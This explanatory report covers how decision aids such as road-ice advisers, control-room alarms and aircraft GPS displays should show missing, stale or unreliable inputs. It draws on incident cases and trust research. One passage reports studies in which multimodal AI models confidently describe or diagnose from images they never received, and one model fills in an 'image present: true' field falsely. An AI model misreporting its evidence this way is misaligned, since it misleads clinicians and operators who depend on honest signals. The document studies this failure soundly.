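# Showing missing and unreliable data to operators of automated decision aids

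## What an operator needs to know about an aid's inputs

An automated decision aid turns data into a warning, diagnosis or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Examples include collision warnings in aircraft and cars, sepsis scores on hospital wards, route advice on ships and alarm panels in power stations. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 publications on matching people's trust to what a system can do. They found such aids in every field they covered, from luggage screening to orange-juice pasteurisation. They distinguish these aids from systems that take over a task altogether, such as self-driving cars, but note that an operator who passively accepts all advice has in effect delegated the task. Systems that act by themselves but depend on a person to step in raise the same problem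 of trust, since that person has to know when to do so.

An aid computes its advice from inputs, meaning sensor readings and data feeds. Inputs can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a broken cable, an iced-over lens or a slow network link, and the aid may keep issuing recommendations that look the same as before. An input-status indicator is any mark, message or sound that alerts the operator to such a failure. Its content should depend on how inputs fail and what the operator has to decide.

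### From sensor to recommendation

The example used throughout is invented. A road authority has an aid that advises its duty officer whether to close a bridge because of ice. The aid has three inputs: a probe in the road that measures surface temperature, a camera pointed along the deck, and a weather-radar feed showing where rain or snow is falling. Ice forms on 100 of 1,000 winter nights. When all three inputs are working, the aid warns on 90% of icy nights and 10% of ice-free ones. The officer may close the bridge even if the aid hasn't warned of ice, or keep it open despite a warning.

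Several steps, connected by communication links, lie between the cold road and the officer's screen. The probe produces an electrical signal, which an acquisition unit samples and a processor converts into degrees. A logic unit then checks the temperature, camera data and radar data against a set of criteria to determine whether to issue a warning.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review on which the agency bases its guidance for control-room design, describes much the same chain in nuclear plants. Displays there can draw on any point in the chain, though most draw on the signal processors and logic units. Operators therefore usually see processed data rather than direct sensor readings, and a broken link in the chain can lose as much information as a broken sensor.

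The aid reduces many different combinations of temperatures, images and radar echoes to either a warning or no warning, and neither output shows the readings behind it.

### Why a failure can leave the advice looking normal

Suppose the probe's cable breaks on a mild evening and the software holds the last good reading, 3 °C. The aid gives no warning all night, as it does on most nights when everything works. Most winter nights are ice-free, so the lack of a warning will usually be correct, and the officer may go weeks without a bad outcome that would expose the fault.

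A value calculated from a faulty sensor's readings can hide the fault because it is consistent with them. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson, whose work the NRC review summarises, used the example of a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out. If sensors measure only the level and the outflow, the display must calculate the inflow from these readings. When the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow also rises, so the operator sees consistent values for a tank that is filling. A third sensor, on the inlet pipe, would show that an instrument was faulty, because the level reading would rise while the measured inflow and outflow stayed equal.

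Reising and Sanderson then asked four groups of 11 students to diagnose process and sensor faults in a simulated pasteuriser. The only group to get more than half its diagnoses right had the full set of sensors and a graphical display that showed how the values related to one another. The group with the same display but the smaller set of sensors did worst. Error rates from students running a simplified plant are a poor guide to those of a trained crew, but the ambiguity is in the display, so a trained crew would face it too.

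A digital display can also freeze when its processor locks up. The last reading may stay on the screen, and if it is within the normal range, nothing looks wrong. A frozen alarm panel is even harder to notice, because a dark panel normally means there are no alarms. In one event in the NRC review, the overhead alarm panel in a nuclear control room locked up and the crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator discovered the failure by luck, when an alarm came through on an auxiliary printer but the matching window on the panel stayed dark.

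AI models that take both pictures and text can produce a fluent answer even when they receive no picture. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models with questions about images but left the images out. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. If an upload fails, an operator may therefore get a description of a picture the model never received. *MIRAGE* found nothing in such answers to distinguish them from answers about real images. In a medical example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), one model was asked where a mass on a scan originated and answered "the pituitary gland" both when it had an unrelated image and when it had a blank one.

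In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three later models that one image was attached to each request, but attached none. The models had to reply by filling in a form with fixed fields, as they might in hospital software. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to diagnose, while GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for every type of patient Vohra described. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly declined, but for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it entered melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined all 100 times.

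In 62 of those 94 replies, the explanatory text acknowledged that there was no image. A doctor reading the text would have seen this warning, but a program reading only the diagnosis field would not have received it. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, and it read "true" in all 100 replies. All three models now have successors, so the rates are out of date, but a pipeline can still drop a caveat before it reaches the person who needs it. That person often has no other way to find out that evidence is missing. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out, whoever checks a radiology report may never have seen the model's input, so checking takes little effort only when the output signals that evidence is missing.

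### Five conditions of an input

"Sensor failure" covers several situations that call for different responses.

| Condition | What the aid has to work with | Everyday instance | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No data | A kitchen thermometer with a flat battery | The radar feed cuts out |
| Stale | A value that was correct when measured but is too old for its present use | A weather app with no signal, still showing the morning's temperature | The newest radar picture is 40 minutes old |
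| Degraded | Data that are less accurate or less complete than normal | A reversing camera with mud on the lens | Wet snow covers half the camera's view |
| Filled in | An estimate in place of a missing value | A satnav that moves the car along the map inside a tunnel | The software estimates the road temperature from a nearby weather station |
| Wrong but plausible | A false value that looks like a true one | Bathroom scales that read two kilos light | The probe has worked loose and measures the air, which is warmer than the road |

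One fault can produce several conditions in the data that reaches the aid and the operator. A broken cable, for example, causes a dropout, a period in which an input delivers no data. The dropout is easy to see only if the software leaves the gap empty. If the software holds the last reading instead, that reading soon becomes a stale value. If it computes a substitute, the result is a filled-in value, which statisticians call an imputed value.

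Whether a reading is too old depends on its use as well as its age. A road temperature from 40 minutes ago may be good enough on a steady, overcast night but badly misleading once the sky clears. In a chemical plant that the NRC review describes, a process upset overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. The operators did not know this, so they kept moving valves and waiting for the display to respond, until some valves were fully open and others fully closed. That made the upset worse and ended in an emergency shutdown.

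A degraded input is hard to handle because it still carries some information. In experiments with a simulated system of heated reservoirs, also in the NRC review, Olivier St-Cyr and Kim Vicente found that students generally took longer to bring the system to a steady state as the noise in its sensors grew. The students could still do the task with noisy readings, and without the readings they would have had nothing to work from. The officer with the camera under wet snow faces the same choice between using a degraded input and discarding it.

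Filled-in values are common in medicine because patients' records seldom hold every figure a risk score needs. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) reports that 15 of the clinicians asked about such scores said they almost trusted them despite the gaps. One clinician objected to the usual practice of filling in an average: "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." Most said they would ignore an item if the software had filled in a zero, which they could do only because they knew which item it was.

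Software that fills in a missing value can record that it did so and label the result as an estimate, but a wrong but plausible value has no such record or label if no one has detected the error. In June 2006, a software fault at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida made the calculated feedwater flow slightly too low. The calculation of reactor power used that figure and also came out too low, so the operator, acting reasonably on a believable number, raised the power past the licensed limit.

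### Trust, compliance and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They distinguish this attitude from the behaviour that may follow, since an operator can trust an aid but not use it because there isn't time or it takes too much effort.

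Lee and See's central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse. They add that trust can be more or less specific. Trust with high functional specificity distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system. Trust with high temporal specificity follows the system's capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only its capability over the long run.

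Because an aid's inputs can fail, an operator's trust in it needs temporal specificity, meaning that it changes as the aid's reliability changes. A duty officer who has watched the aid perform well for three winters has good reason to trust it, but the same trust may be too much on the night the probe fails. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Calibrated trust in an aid with intermittent inputs matches how often the aid is right under the present conditions. Operators can't judge this from the aid's track record alone, because the record averages over good nights and bad.

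The way an input fails also seems to affect operators' trust. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, two crews worked through simulated nuclear accidents in which some instruments gave no indication or a false one. The operators reported less trust in the displays when information was incorrect than when it was missing. Two crews were too few for statistical conclusions, but the result favours showing no value over showing a wrong one.

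Operators show trust in a warning system in two ways, which Meyer named compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting on a warning, as when an officer closes a bridge after receiving one. Reliance is taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, and so leaving the bridge open. In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings turn out to be true, and reliance on how often all is well when there is no warning.

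The accuracy of an aid's warnings can affect whether people rely on its all-clear signals. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. In the aided rounds, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" came before each image. Raising the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, the students showed no reliance on the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. They did rely on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right.

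If a camera image makes wet tarmac on the bridge look like ice, the aid gives needless warnings, and the officer has reason to comply with them less readily. If a probe sticks at 3 °C, the aid stays silent when there is ice, and the officer has reason to rely less on its silence. But if the officer reacts as the students did, a run of needless warnings will also reduce trust in the aid's silence, even where that silence is still reliable.

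Researchers use the word "reliance" in both broad and narrow senses. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 recent experiments on AI advice, a field where reliance means adopting the advice, whatever it is. Lee and See also use the word broadly, to mean using automation at all. Meyer's narrower sense, relying on an aid's silence, is the useful one for input failures, because a lost input can make the silence less reliable while leaving the aid's warnings as good as before.

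### The operator's three questions

A message such as "sensor fault 14" may be accurate without helping the duty officer, who needs to know which input is affected, whether it matters to this recommendation, and what to do instead.

An operator needs to know more than which part is broken, because one bad sensor can contaminate every value that depends on it. Under the NRC guidance, displays should therefore let operators distinguish between values entered by a person, values read directly from a sensor, values derived from other sensors, and higher-order figures such as the overall status of a safety function. Displays should also mark the quality of the information, for example as valid, invalid, unvalidated or estimated, and give access to the individual readings so that operators can trace a problem to its source. The message "road probe: no data since 01:40" would give the officer most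 of this information.

Whether losing the radar matters depends on the conditions that night. If the probe reads 8 °C, the loss changes nothing, because no ice will form. At 0 °C, the decision may depend on the radar. The dropout deserves the officer's attention only in the second case, and an indicator that treats both cases alike will often produce nuisance indications, which are either false or true but of no consequence for the decision. Some of the faults the Halden crews missed were in instruments that had no bearing on the part of the accident they were dealing with, which gives some support for judging a failure by its relevance to the current task.

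The operator also needs to know what to do instead, which may be to consult another source, send a patrol to look at the road, or close the bridge as a precaution, and whether to keep using the aid at all. Under the NRC guidance, designers should decide in advance whether operators can keep using a graphical display when its instruments fail. The crew with the failed alarm panel had no procedure for losing their alarms or for turning to other indications in the control room, and no training for the situation, so they would have had to improvise even with a prompt and accurate message about the fault.

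## Detecting that an input has failed

An indicator can report only the failures that the system detects. To design the detection, the designer first lists the ways each input can fail, what the aid would receive in each case, and a check that would detect the failure. This is part of a wider exercise that engineers call a failure modes and effects analysis. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010), an early draft of the NRC review, assesses how selected failures of a nuclear plant's digital feedwater system might affect the operators' displays and performance.

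Part of the list for the bridge might look like this:

| Input | Way of failing | What the aid receives | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road probe | The cable breaks | Nothing, or the last reading repeated | "Still alive" signal; test for a reading that never changes |
| Road probe | It works loose and measures the air | Believable temperatures, slightly too warm | Comparison with other probes |
| Camera | Wet snow covers the lens | A blurred or partly white image | Learned detector of poor images |
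| Camera | The video software freezes | The same sharp image over and over | Timestamp |
| Radar feed | The network link slows | A correct picture, 40 minutes old | Timestamp |
| System clock | It jumps or drifts | Correct readings with the wrong ages | Comparison with a second clock |

Designers can easily overlook the clock because few people think of it as a sensor. In *GNSS RFI*, a presentation on interference with satellite navigation, Boeing engineer Murphy (2026) points out that many airliner functions use the GPS date and time without cross-checking them. If the designer can't find a check for a failure, that failure should stay on the list as a known gap, since the officer's procedures may have to cover it.

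### The checks and what they miss

The simplest check is a regular signal called a heartbeat. The unit that reads the bridge probe sends a short message every ten seconds, and a timer in the aid restarts whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches thirty seconds, the aid marks the probe as missing. Waiting for three missed messages avoids flagging every brief network fault, and the half-minute delay hardly matters for ice, though it would matter for a car's braking radar. A heartbeat proves only that the part sending it is running, so the unit will keep sending heartbeats even if the cable between it and the probe has snapped.

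A timestamp lets the aid check whether a reading is older than a set limit. The stamp has to be applied where the measurement is made, because if the receiving computer stamps readings on arrival, a radar picture that spent 40 minutes in a queue looks new. The clocks also have to agree. Pilots and controllers exchange text messages over a data link, and each message from the aircraft carries a time from the aircraft's own clock. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes how interference can shift that clock. The ground system then finds that the times don't match and may end the connection, even if the pilot sent the message only moments ago.

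Range limits reject values that can't be true, such as a road temperature of 90 °C on a winter night. Rate limits reject changes that are too fast, such as a fall of 10 °C in a minute. Another test flags readings that change too little. A working probe's readings usually vary slightly, so an identical figure for an hour suggests that the software is holding an old one. Grid control rooms in North America use similar criteria. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), from NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, lists values outside a set range, measurements that have not changed within a set time, and measurements that someone has replaced by hand.

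These limits can't detect an error that produces a plausible reading. A loose probe that reads 2 °C warmer than an icy deck passes all of them, and so does a probe that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week. Tighter limits would catch more such errors but would also reject true readings in unusual weather, when the officer most needs them.

Comparing sensors is the main way to detect believable errors. If two probes differ by 3 °C, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. With three, the aid can usually discard the one that disagrees with the other two. The values must come from separate measurements, because a figure calculated from a faulty sensor will agree with it, as the inflow did in the tank example. Comparison also fails when one cause affects all the sensors. Three probes of the same make, in the same patch of road under the same slush, may all give the same wrong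 temperature. An infrared thermometer on a post is less likely to share their error, but it measures the surface from above while the probes sit in the road, so its readings will sometimes differ from theirs even when all the sensors are working.

Range checks are not enough for camera images, because a covered lens can still produce pixels that are all within range. Designers can instead train a model on images that people have labelled as usable or unusable, and have the aid flag the camera when a new image scores below a threshold. In cars, systems such as Tesla's degradation detection system judge whether camera images are usable. A learned detector is dependable only for the kinds of poor image in its training data. If those images showed only fog and snow, it may miss a lens smeared with road salt. It may also flag a clear view of an evenly snow-covered deck, which has as little contrast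 as a covered lens. If the video feed freezes on an image from a bright afternoon, the detector could keep giving it an excellent score all night.

### How status travels with a value

Once a check finds a fault in a value, every program that later uses the value needs a record of that fault. Many data standards therefore attach a status code to each value.

Airliners use ARINC 429, a standard for sending data between avionics units in words of 32 bits. Eight bits identify the quantity, such as airspeed, and most of the others hold its value. Two more, the sign/status matrix, hold a code. For numbers in ordinary binary form, the codes have these meanings:

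| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation |
| 10 | Functional test: the value comes from a test, not a measurement |
| 01 | No computed data: the value is unavailable, but not because of a fault |
| 00 | Failure warning: the sender has found a fault that makes the value unreliable |

The "no computed data" status lets a display distinguish a broken instrument from one that has nothing to measure, such as a radio altimeter too high above the ground to get an echo. However, the receiver has to decode the status according to the word's format. In words that carry on/off settings instead of numbers, 00 means normal and 11 means failure, so a program that uses the wrong format will get the status backwards.

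Factories and utilities often use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between equipment from different makers. It sorts values into good, uncertain and bad, and a longer code can give the reason. If the bridge probe's cable broke and the software kept reporting the last reading of 3 °C, the right code would be "uncertain, last usable value". An average of three probes, two of them dead, could carry "uncertain, subnormal", meaning too few of its sources are good. The code "good, local override" could mislead a designer, because the standard allows it when someone has disconnected an input and set a value by hand. A display that marks only uncertain and bad values would show that manual entry as normal, although NERC counts such entries among the data-quality issues that a control room may need to identify.

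Any program that handles a reading on its way to the display can discard the status code. Suppose the aid receives 3.0 °C with "uncertain, last usable value" and its software reads only the number. The stale 3.0 is then identical to a fresh one, so the display can't mark it, the warning logic gives it full weight, and anyone who studies the log after an accident will think the night was mild. Averaging can do the same damage, because a mean of ten readings looks ordinary even if six of them were bad. A cautious rule is to give every calculated value the worst status of any input it depends on. A machine-learning model needs the status as an extra input beside each value. It also needs examples of failed inputs in its training data, or it can't learn what the code implies.

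Software can also receive a status message and process it wrongly. AIN (2026) reported that some Collins satellite-navigation receivers mishandle an integrity alert from EGNOS, the European service that corrects and monitors GPS. The defect became known only after EGNOS updated its ground system in November 2023. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the defect may make some satellite-guided approaches unavailable. The FAA recommended an upgrade, while its European counterpart, EASA, had already required replacement. Tests against the old ground system could have missed the defect, so a change to the sending system is a reason to retest how receivers handle status codes.

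### The alarm system that stopped in August 2003

On 14 August 2003, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on software that compared grid measurements with set limits and sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a voltage went out of range. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known about the stall. Because they did not know, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

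At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system switched to a backup, as designed. The alarm program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The system automatically paged the company's IT staff after each failure, and they set to work without telling the operators. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and the alarm program was still frozen.

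The operators had other clues. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for the event and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The IT staff first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 15:42. Soon after 16:00, the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

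NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) put part of the blame on the operators, who went about an hour and a half without a new alarm before suspecting a fault. The long silence was a clue, but quiet periods also occur on a healthy grid, and the operators were also running the power system. NERC's later standard, *TOP-010-1*, instead requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. The monitor can use a heartbeat, but NERC adds that it must not fail along with the processor.

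A heartbeat alone might not have been enough at FirstEnergy. The paging system detected the server failures, but it alerted the IT staff and not the operators who relied on the alarms. The diagnostics after the restart tested whether the alarm program was running, but the operators needed to know whether it could still produce an alarm. A better test would feed in an artificial event every few minutes and confirm that the alarm reached the operators' console.

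### False GPS positions that look valid

Interference with satellite navigation can also defeat detection by supplying a false position that passes the checks. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals until the receiver loses its position. According to CANSO, aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver compute a wrong position or time. CANSO warned in April 2026 that current aircraft systems do not detect spoofing automatically and give the crew no specific alert. Most spoofing comes from military activity around conflict zones and is not aimed at airliners.

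The crew can't always tell jamming from spoofing by their effects. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), part of a pilot's manual, explains that a spoofer with only partial control of a receiver has much the same effect as a jammer. If the spoofer has full control and the crew doesn't detect it, the guidance is misleading for as long as the false signals last. Jamming can also produce wrong data. A specialist told Aerospace Innovations that at some distances from a jammer, the interference is strong enough to disrupt a receiver but too weak to disable it.

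A spoofed position passes most of the checks described above. The receiver is running, the reading is fresh, and the coordinates may be only a few miles from the truth. Many receivers also check the satellite signals against one another. A position fix normally takes four satellites, so signals from any others should be consistent with it. But a spoofer that imitates a legitimate set of satellites can sometimes evade this test, according to a flight-software company quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. A second GPS receiver is little help, because it picks up the same false signals.

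Aircraft also have inertial sensors and can use ground radio beacons, which provide independent checks on GPS. Murphy notes that several aircraft systems compare GPS with other sensors, but that their designers had signal failures in mind and nobody has quantified how well the comparisons work against spoofing. Other systems do little or no validation. Crews could therefore receive misleading guidance without any warning.

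The false position then reaches the terrain-warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and calls "Pull up" if there is high ground ahead. A false position near a mountain can trigger that warning even when the aircraft is at a safe height. In April 2024, a crew with clearance to land was at 1,800 feet in clear weather when a ground-proximity alert went off. They broke off the approach and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure stopped at 2,000. No aircraft happened to be above them. CANSO attributes the event to interference and considers such climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control. A false terrain alert can also suppress a genuine warning of a collision with another aircraft.

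One air traffic control region beside a conflict zone logged 2,653 reports of interference in 2024, including 799 of spoofing. Ground-proximity alerts went off in 32 cases. Nine crews made uncoordinated climbs, and one of these brought two aircraft too close together at about 38,000 feet. The true numbers are probably higher, because crews do not report every event. Errors can also spread from one aid to another. Some weather radars take their position from the terrain-warning system, and CANSO relays crew reports of radar failing to detect thunderstorms after spoofing.

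Estimates of how often aircraft meet interference vary with the source and what it counts. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, found 28 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57 in 2025. Murphy reports a much higher rate: software on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s recorded symptoms on about 30% of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. Boeing counted false positions and clock errors as well as lost signals, and it sampled long-haul aircraft, whose routes may cross the affected regions more often. Of the affected flights, 72% lost the signal. On 19%, or about 17,000 flights, a receiver had a position or altitude error, or unusually high uncertainty about its altitude.

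The problem can continue after an aircraft leaves the area of interference. About 8% of the affected Boeing flights had not recovered before landing, and IATA found that receivers often took more than half an hour to recover. An indicator that cleared as soon as the interference stopped would therefore be wrong on many flights.

Repeated false warnings also make operators trust true ones less. CANSO warns that pilots may come to ignore a genuine terrain alert. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* (2026) allows pilots to inhibit nuisance terrain alerts, which ends the distraction but leaves them without a warning if the ground really is close.

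Changes to the equipment have been slow. In February 2025 a Honeywell engineer said that receivers able to detect and counter interference were "years away" (Carey, 2025, *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’*). The company planned to improve its terrain-warning system sooner, in 2026. Honeywell describes new alert logic to reduce nuisance calls and a way for the look-ahead function to use other sources of navigation. It now promotes its Mark V-A terrain-warning unit as better protected against interference, but gives no test results. In August 2026 Murphy still listed updates to Boeing's terrain-warning systems and receivers as work in progress. The first standard suitable for certifying new receivers that use two frequencies and several satellite systems was due in early 2027.

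For now, the crew does much of the detection. Some Garmin equipment may show the message "GPS CHECK POSITION", and the manual lists an incorrect wind reading as another sign of spoofing. The avionics calculate wind by comparing the aircraft's motion over the ground with its motion through the air, so a false ground speed produces a false wind reading. A pilot who notices that the display shows strong wind on a calm day is cross-checking different kinds of sensors, which the equipment does poorly or not at all. ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* describes the first phase of an add-on device that would report interference directly to the crew. In July 2026 EASA updated its safety advice with phrases for pilots and controllers to use when interference occurs.

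### How many failures stay hidden

Every detector misses some failures and flags some working inputs, so the duty officer needs to know how likely it is that an input has failed, both when it is flagged and when it is not. Suppose the bridge probe fails on 50 of 1,000 winter nights, and the detector catches 80% of these failures but also flags the probe on 2% of the nights when it is working.

| | Probe failed | Probe healthy | Total |
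|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| No flag | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 flags, 19 are false, or about one in three. This share is high, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of healthy nights, because there are 19 healthy nights for every failure. The chance that the probe has failed is 68% on a night with a flag (40 in 59) and about 1% on a night without one (10 in 941), compared with 5% if there were no detector. The absence of a flag can therefore give the officer some reassurance, but the detector will still miss 10 failures in 1,000 nights.

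Making the detector more sensitive leaves fewer failures hidden but produces more false flags. If it caught 90% of failures but wrongly flagged 6% of healthy nights, only 5 failures would stay hidden, but 57 of the 102 flags would be false. Flags also become less believable when the probe is more reliable. If the probe failed on only 5 nights in 1,000, the original detector would produce 4 true flags and about 20 false ones.

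False flags also add up across inputs. If an aid has ten working inputs, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag each night, it will show at least one false flag on 18% of nights. This is one reason to group and rank alerts.

If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, adding it would leave only 2 of the 50 failures hidden but raise the number of false flags to about 38. The mistakes would probably not be independent, because a broken cable is easy for almost any check to find, while a loose probe with believable readings may get past several. The ten hidden failures are therefore likely to include many in which the officer has no reason to doubt the temperature on the screen.

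The 80% figure probably overstates how well the detector works. To calculate it, someone has to know which nights the probe failed. If a probe sat loose all winter and nobody noticed, the records would list those nights as healthy.

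## Marking values that are missing, filled in or out of date

When the aid's software finds that a reading is missing, stale or filled in, the display has to show that. A status code in the data doesn't help the duty officer unless it changes something on the screen. It is usually best to mark the value itself, because the officer is already looking there.

### Six ways to mark a value

Suppose the bridge probe last reported at 01:40, when the road was at 1.5 °C, and it is now 02:20. The display could mark the reading in any of these ways:

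| Mark | On the bridge display | Where it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | An empty temperature field | A quantity that doesn't apply, such as a second probe on a bridge with only one | It looks as if there is nothing to report |
| Dashes | "--.- °C" | A reading that should be there but isn't | They hide the reason and the last value |
| Cross or flag | A red cross over the temperature dial | A reading that is dangerous to act on if wrong | It can hide a reading that is old but still useful |
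| Last value with its age | "1.5 °C, 40 min ago" | A quantity that changes slowly | People read the number and skip the age |
| Gap in a trend line | A line that stops at 01:40 | Showing when the data stopped and for how long | People join the two ends in their heads |
| Marked estimate | "≈ 1 °C, from weather station" | An aid that goes on calculating with the estimate | The estimate looks as solid as a measurement |

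A blank is the weakest of these marks, because an officer new to the display may not know that a number belongs there. Dashes show that a reading is absent but not why, so a radio altimeter out of range looks the same as a broken one. A label beside the dashes, such as "FAIL" or "OUT OF RANGE", would show the reason.

Older cockpit instruments have a flag that drops across the dial when the power or signal fails. Electronic displays often draw a red cross over the instrument instead. Blocking the reading makes sense for airspeed or altitude, where a pilot may act on a wrong figure within seconds, but less so for road temperature, where a reading from 40 minutes ago is still evidence of the current temperature.

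How long the last value stays useful depends on how fast the quantity can change and how close it is to a level that matters. If the road can cool by 2 °C an hour under a clear sky, it could reach freezing 45 minutes after a reading of 1.5 °C, or four hours after a reading of 8 °C. The display could show the old value with its age until that time has passed, then switch to dashes. It should calculate the age from its own clock, because an age sent with each message from the probe would stop increasing when the messages stop.

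Plotting software often draws a straight line across a gap in a trend, which fills in the missing values without marking them. Holding the last reading is no better, because it draws a flat line like those on FirstEnergy's paper charts. Breaking the line avoids both problems, but a short break can disappear when the officer zooms out to a whole week. Shading the missing period keeps it visible.

If the aid keeps calculating with an estimate, the officer needs to see it, or the advice may make no sense. The mark should also show where the estimate came from, since a weather station beside the bridge is better evidence than one in the next valley. The display could also fade by degrees, but this suits an input that worsens gradually, such as a camera in fog, better than it suits a single number.

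### Separating "no data" from "nothing there"

Many pilots fly with a map of rain and storms, made from ground radar data and sent to the cockpit by radio or satellite. Each cell in the map's grid holds either the strength of the radar echo or a code for "no data". A simple display colours only the cells that have an echo, so an area that radar found dry looks the same as an area that no radar has scanned.

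A pilot looking for a way between two storms will naturally head for a blank area on the weather map. If the area is blank because a radar station is out of service, it may contain a third storm. Missing data therefore needs a distinct mark, such as grey hatching, so that a blank area always means that a radar scanned it and detected nothing. If the whole feed has stopped, the map needs a message across it, because otherwise the weather appears clear in every direction.

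An empty map on the bridge officer's radar could mean a dry night or a dead link. A rain gauge reading of 0.0 mm could likewise mean no rain or a broken cable. In both cases the programmer has used the value for "none" to stand for "unknown" as well, perhaps only because the software needed a number. This error hides real hazards without causing false alarms, so it makes the operator rely too much on the aid when it shows no warning.

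### The age shown on a radar map

A cockpit radar map also goes out of date, so the screen usually shows how old it is. In the United States, the map is a mosaic of images from a network of weather radars called NEXRAD. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has warned pilots that the age on the screen can be too low. It issued a safety alert in 2012 and revised it in 2015, according to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*.

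The age on the screen counts from when a computer assembled the radar mosaic. AVweb's *NTSB Warns Pilots* explains that the weather shown is always older than that. Part of the delay is processing time. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* points out that a new mosaic also may not contain new data from every radar. In extreme cases, the oldest data can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the screen.

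Suppose one radar scans a storm at 14:00 and a second radar scans the next county at 14:05. At 14:07 a computer builds a mosaic from the latest scan it has from each. The mosaic appears in the cockpit at 14:08, labeled one minute old because its age is counted from when it was built, but the part that shows the storm is eight minutes old. In eight minutes, an aircraft flying at 150 knots covers 20 nautical miles, a storm moving at 30 knots covers four, and a young storm may also grow.

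In one fatal accident the error was about this large. AOPA, a US association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported that the last three weather images the pilot received would each have shown an age of one minute, though the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aircraft flew into a developing rain shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. The NTSB can't know how the pilot used the map or whether an accurate age would have changed the route, but the displayed age gave the pilot no reason to stay farther from the rain.

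The alert is meant to solve the problem by informing pilots. Aviation Week doubts that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, given how much guidance there is, but its writer found 13 NEXRAD-related accidents in the NTSB's database. That count doesn't show how many pilots the age figure misled, since some may have flown too close to storms for other reasons. Even a pilot who knows that the figure can be wrong can't tell how wrong it is on a particular day.

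A better label would give the age of the oldest scan in the picture or, better still, the oldest along the aircraft's route. This requires each radar's scan time to stay with its part of the mosaic until the picture reaches the cockpit. If those times aren't available, a label of "picture made 1 min ago" would at least be true. Any value an aid calculates from several readings is likewise as old as the oldest reading that matters to it, however recently the calculation ran.

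### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The navigation display on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed a correct mark for more than 33 hours, and nobody acted on it. On 10 June 1995 the ship, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a GPS antenna cable.

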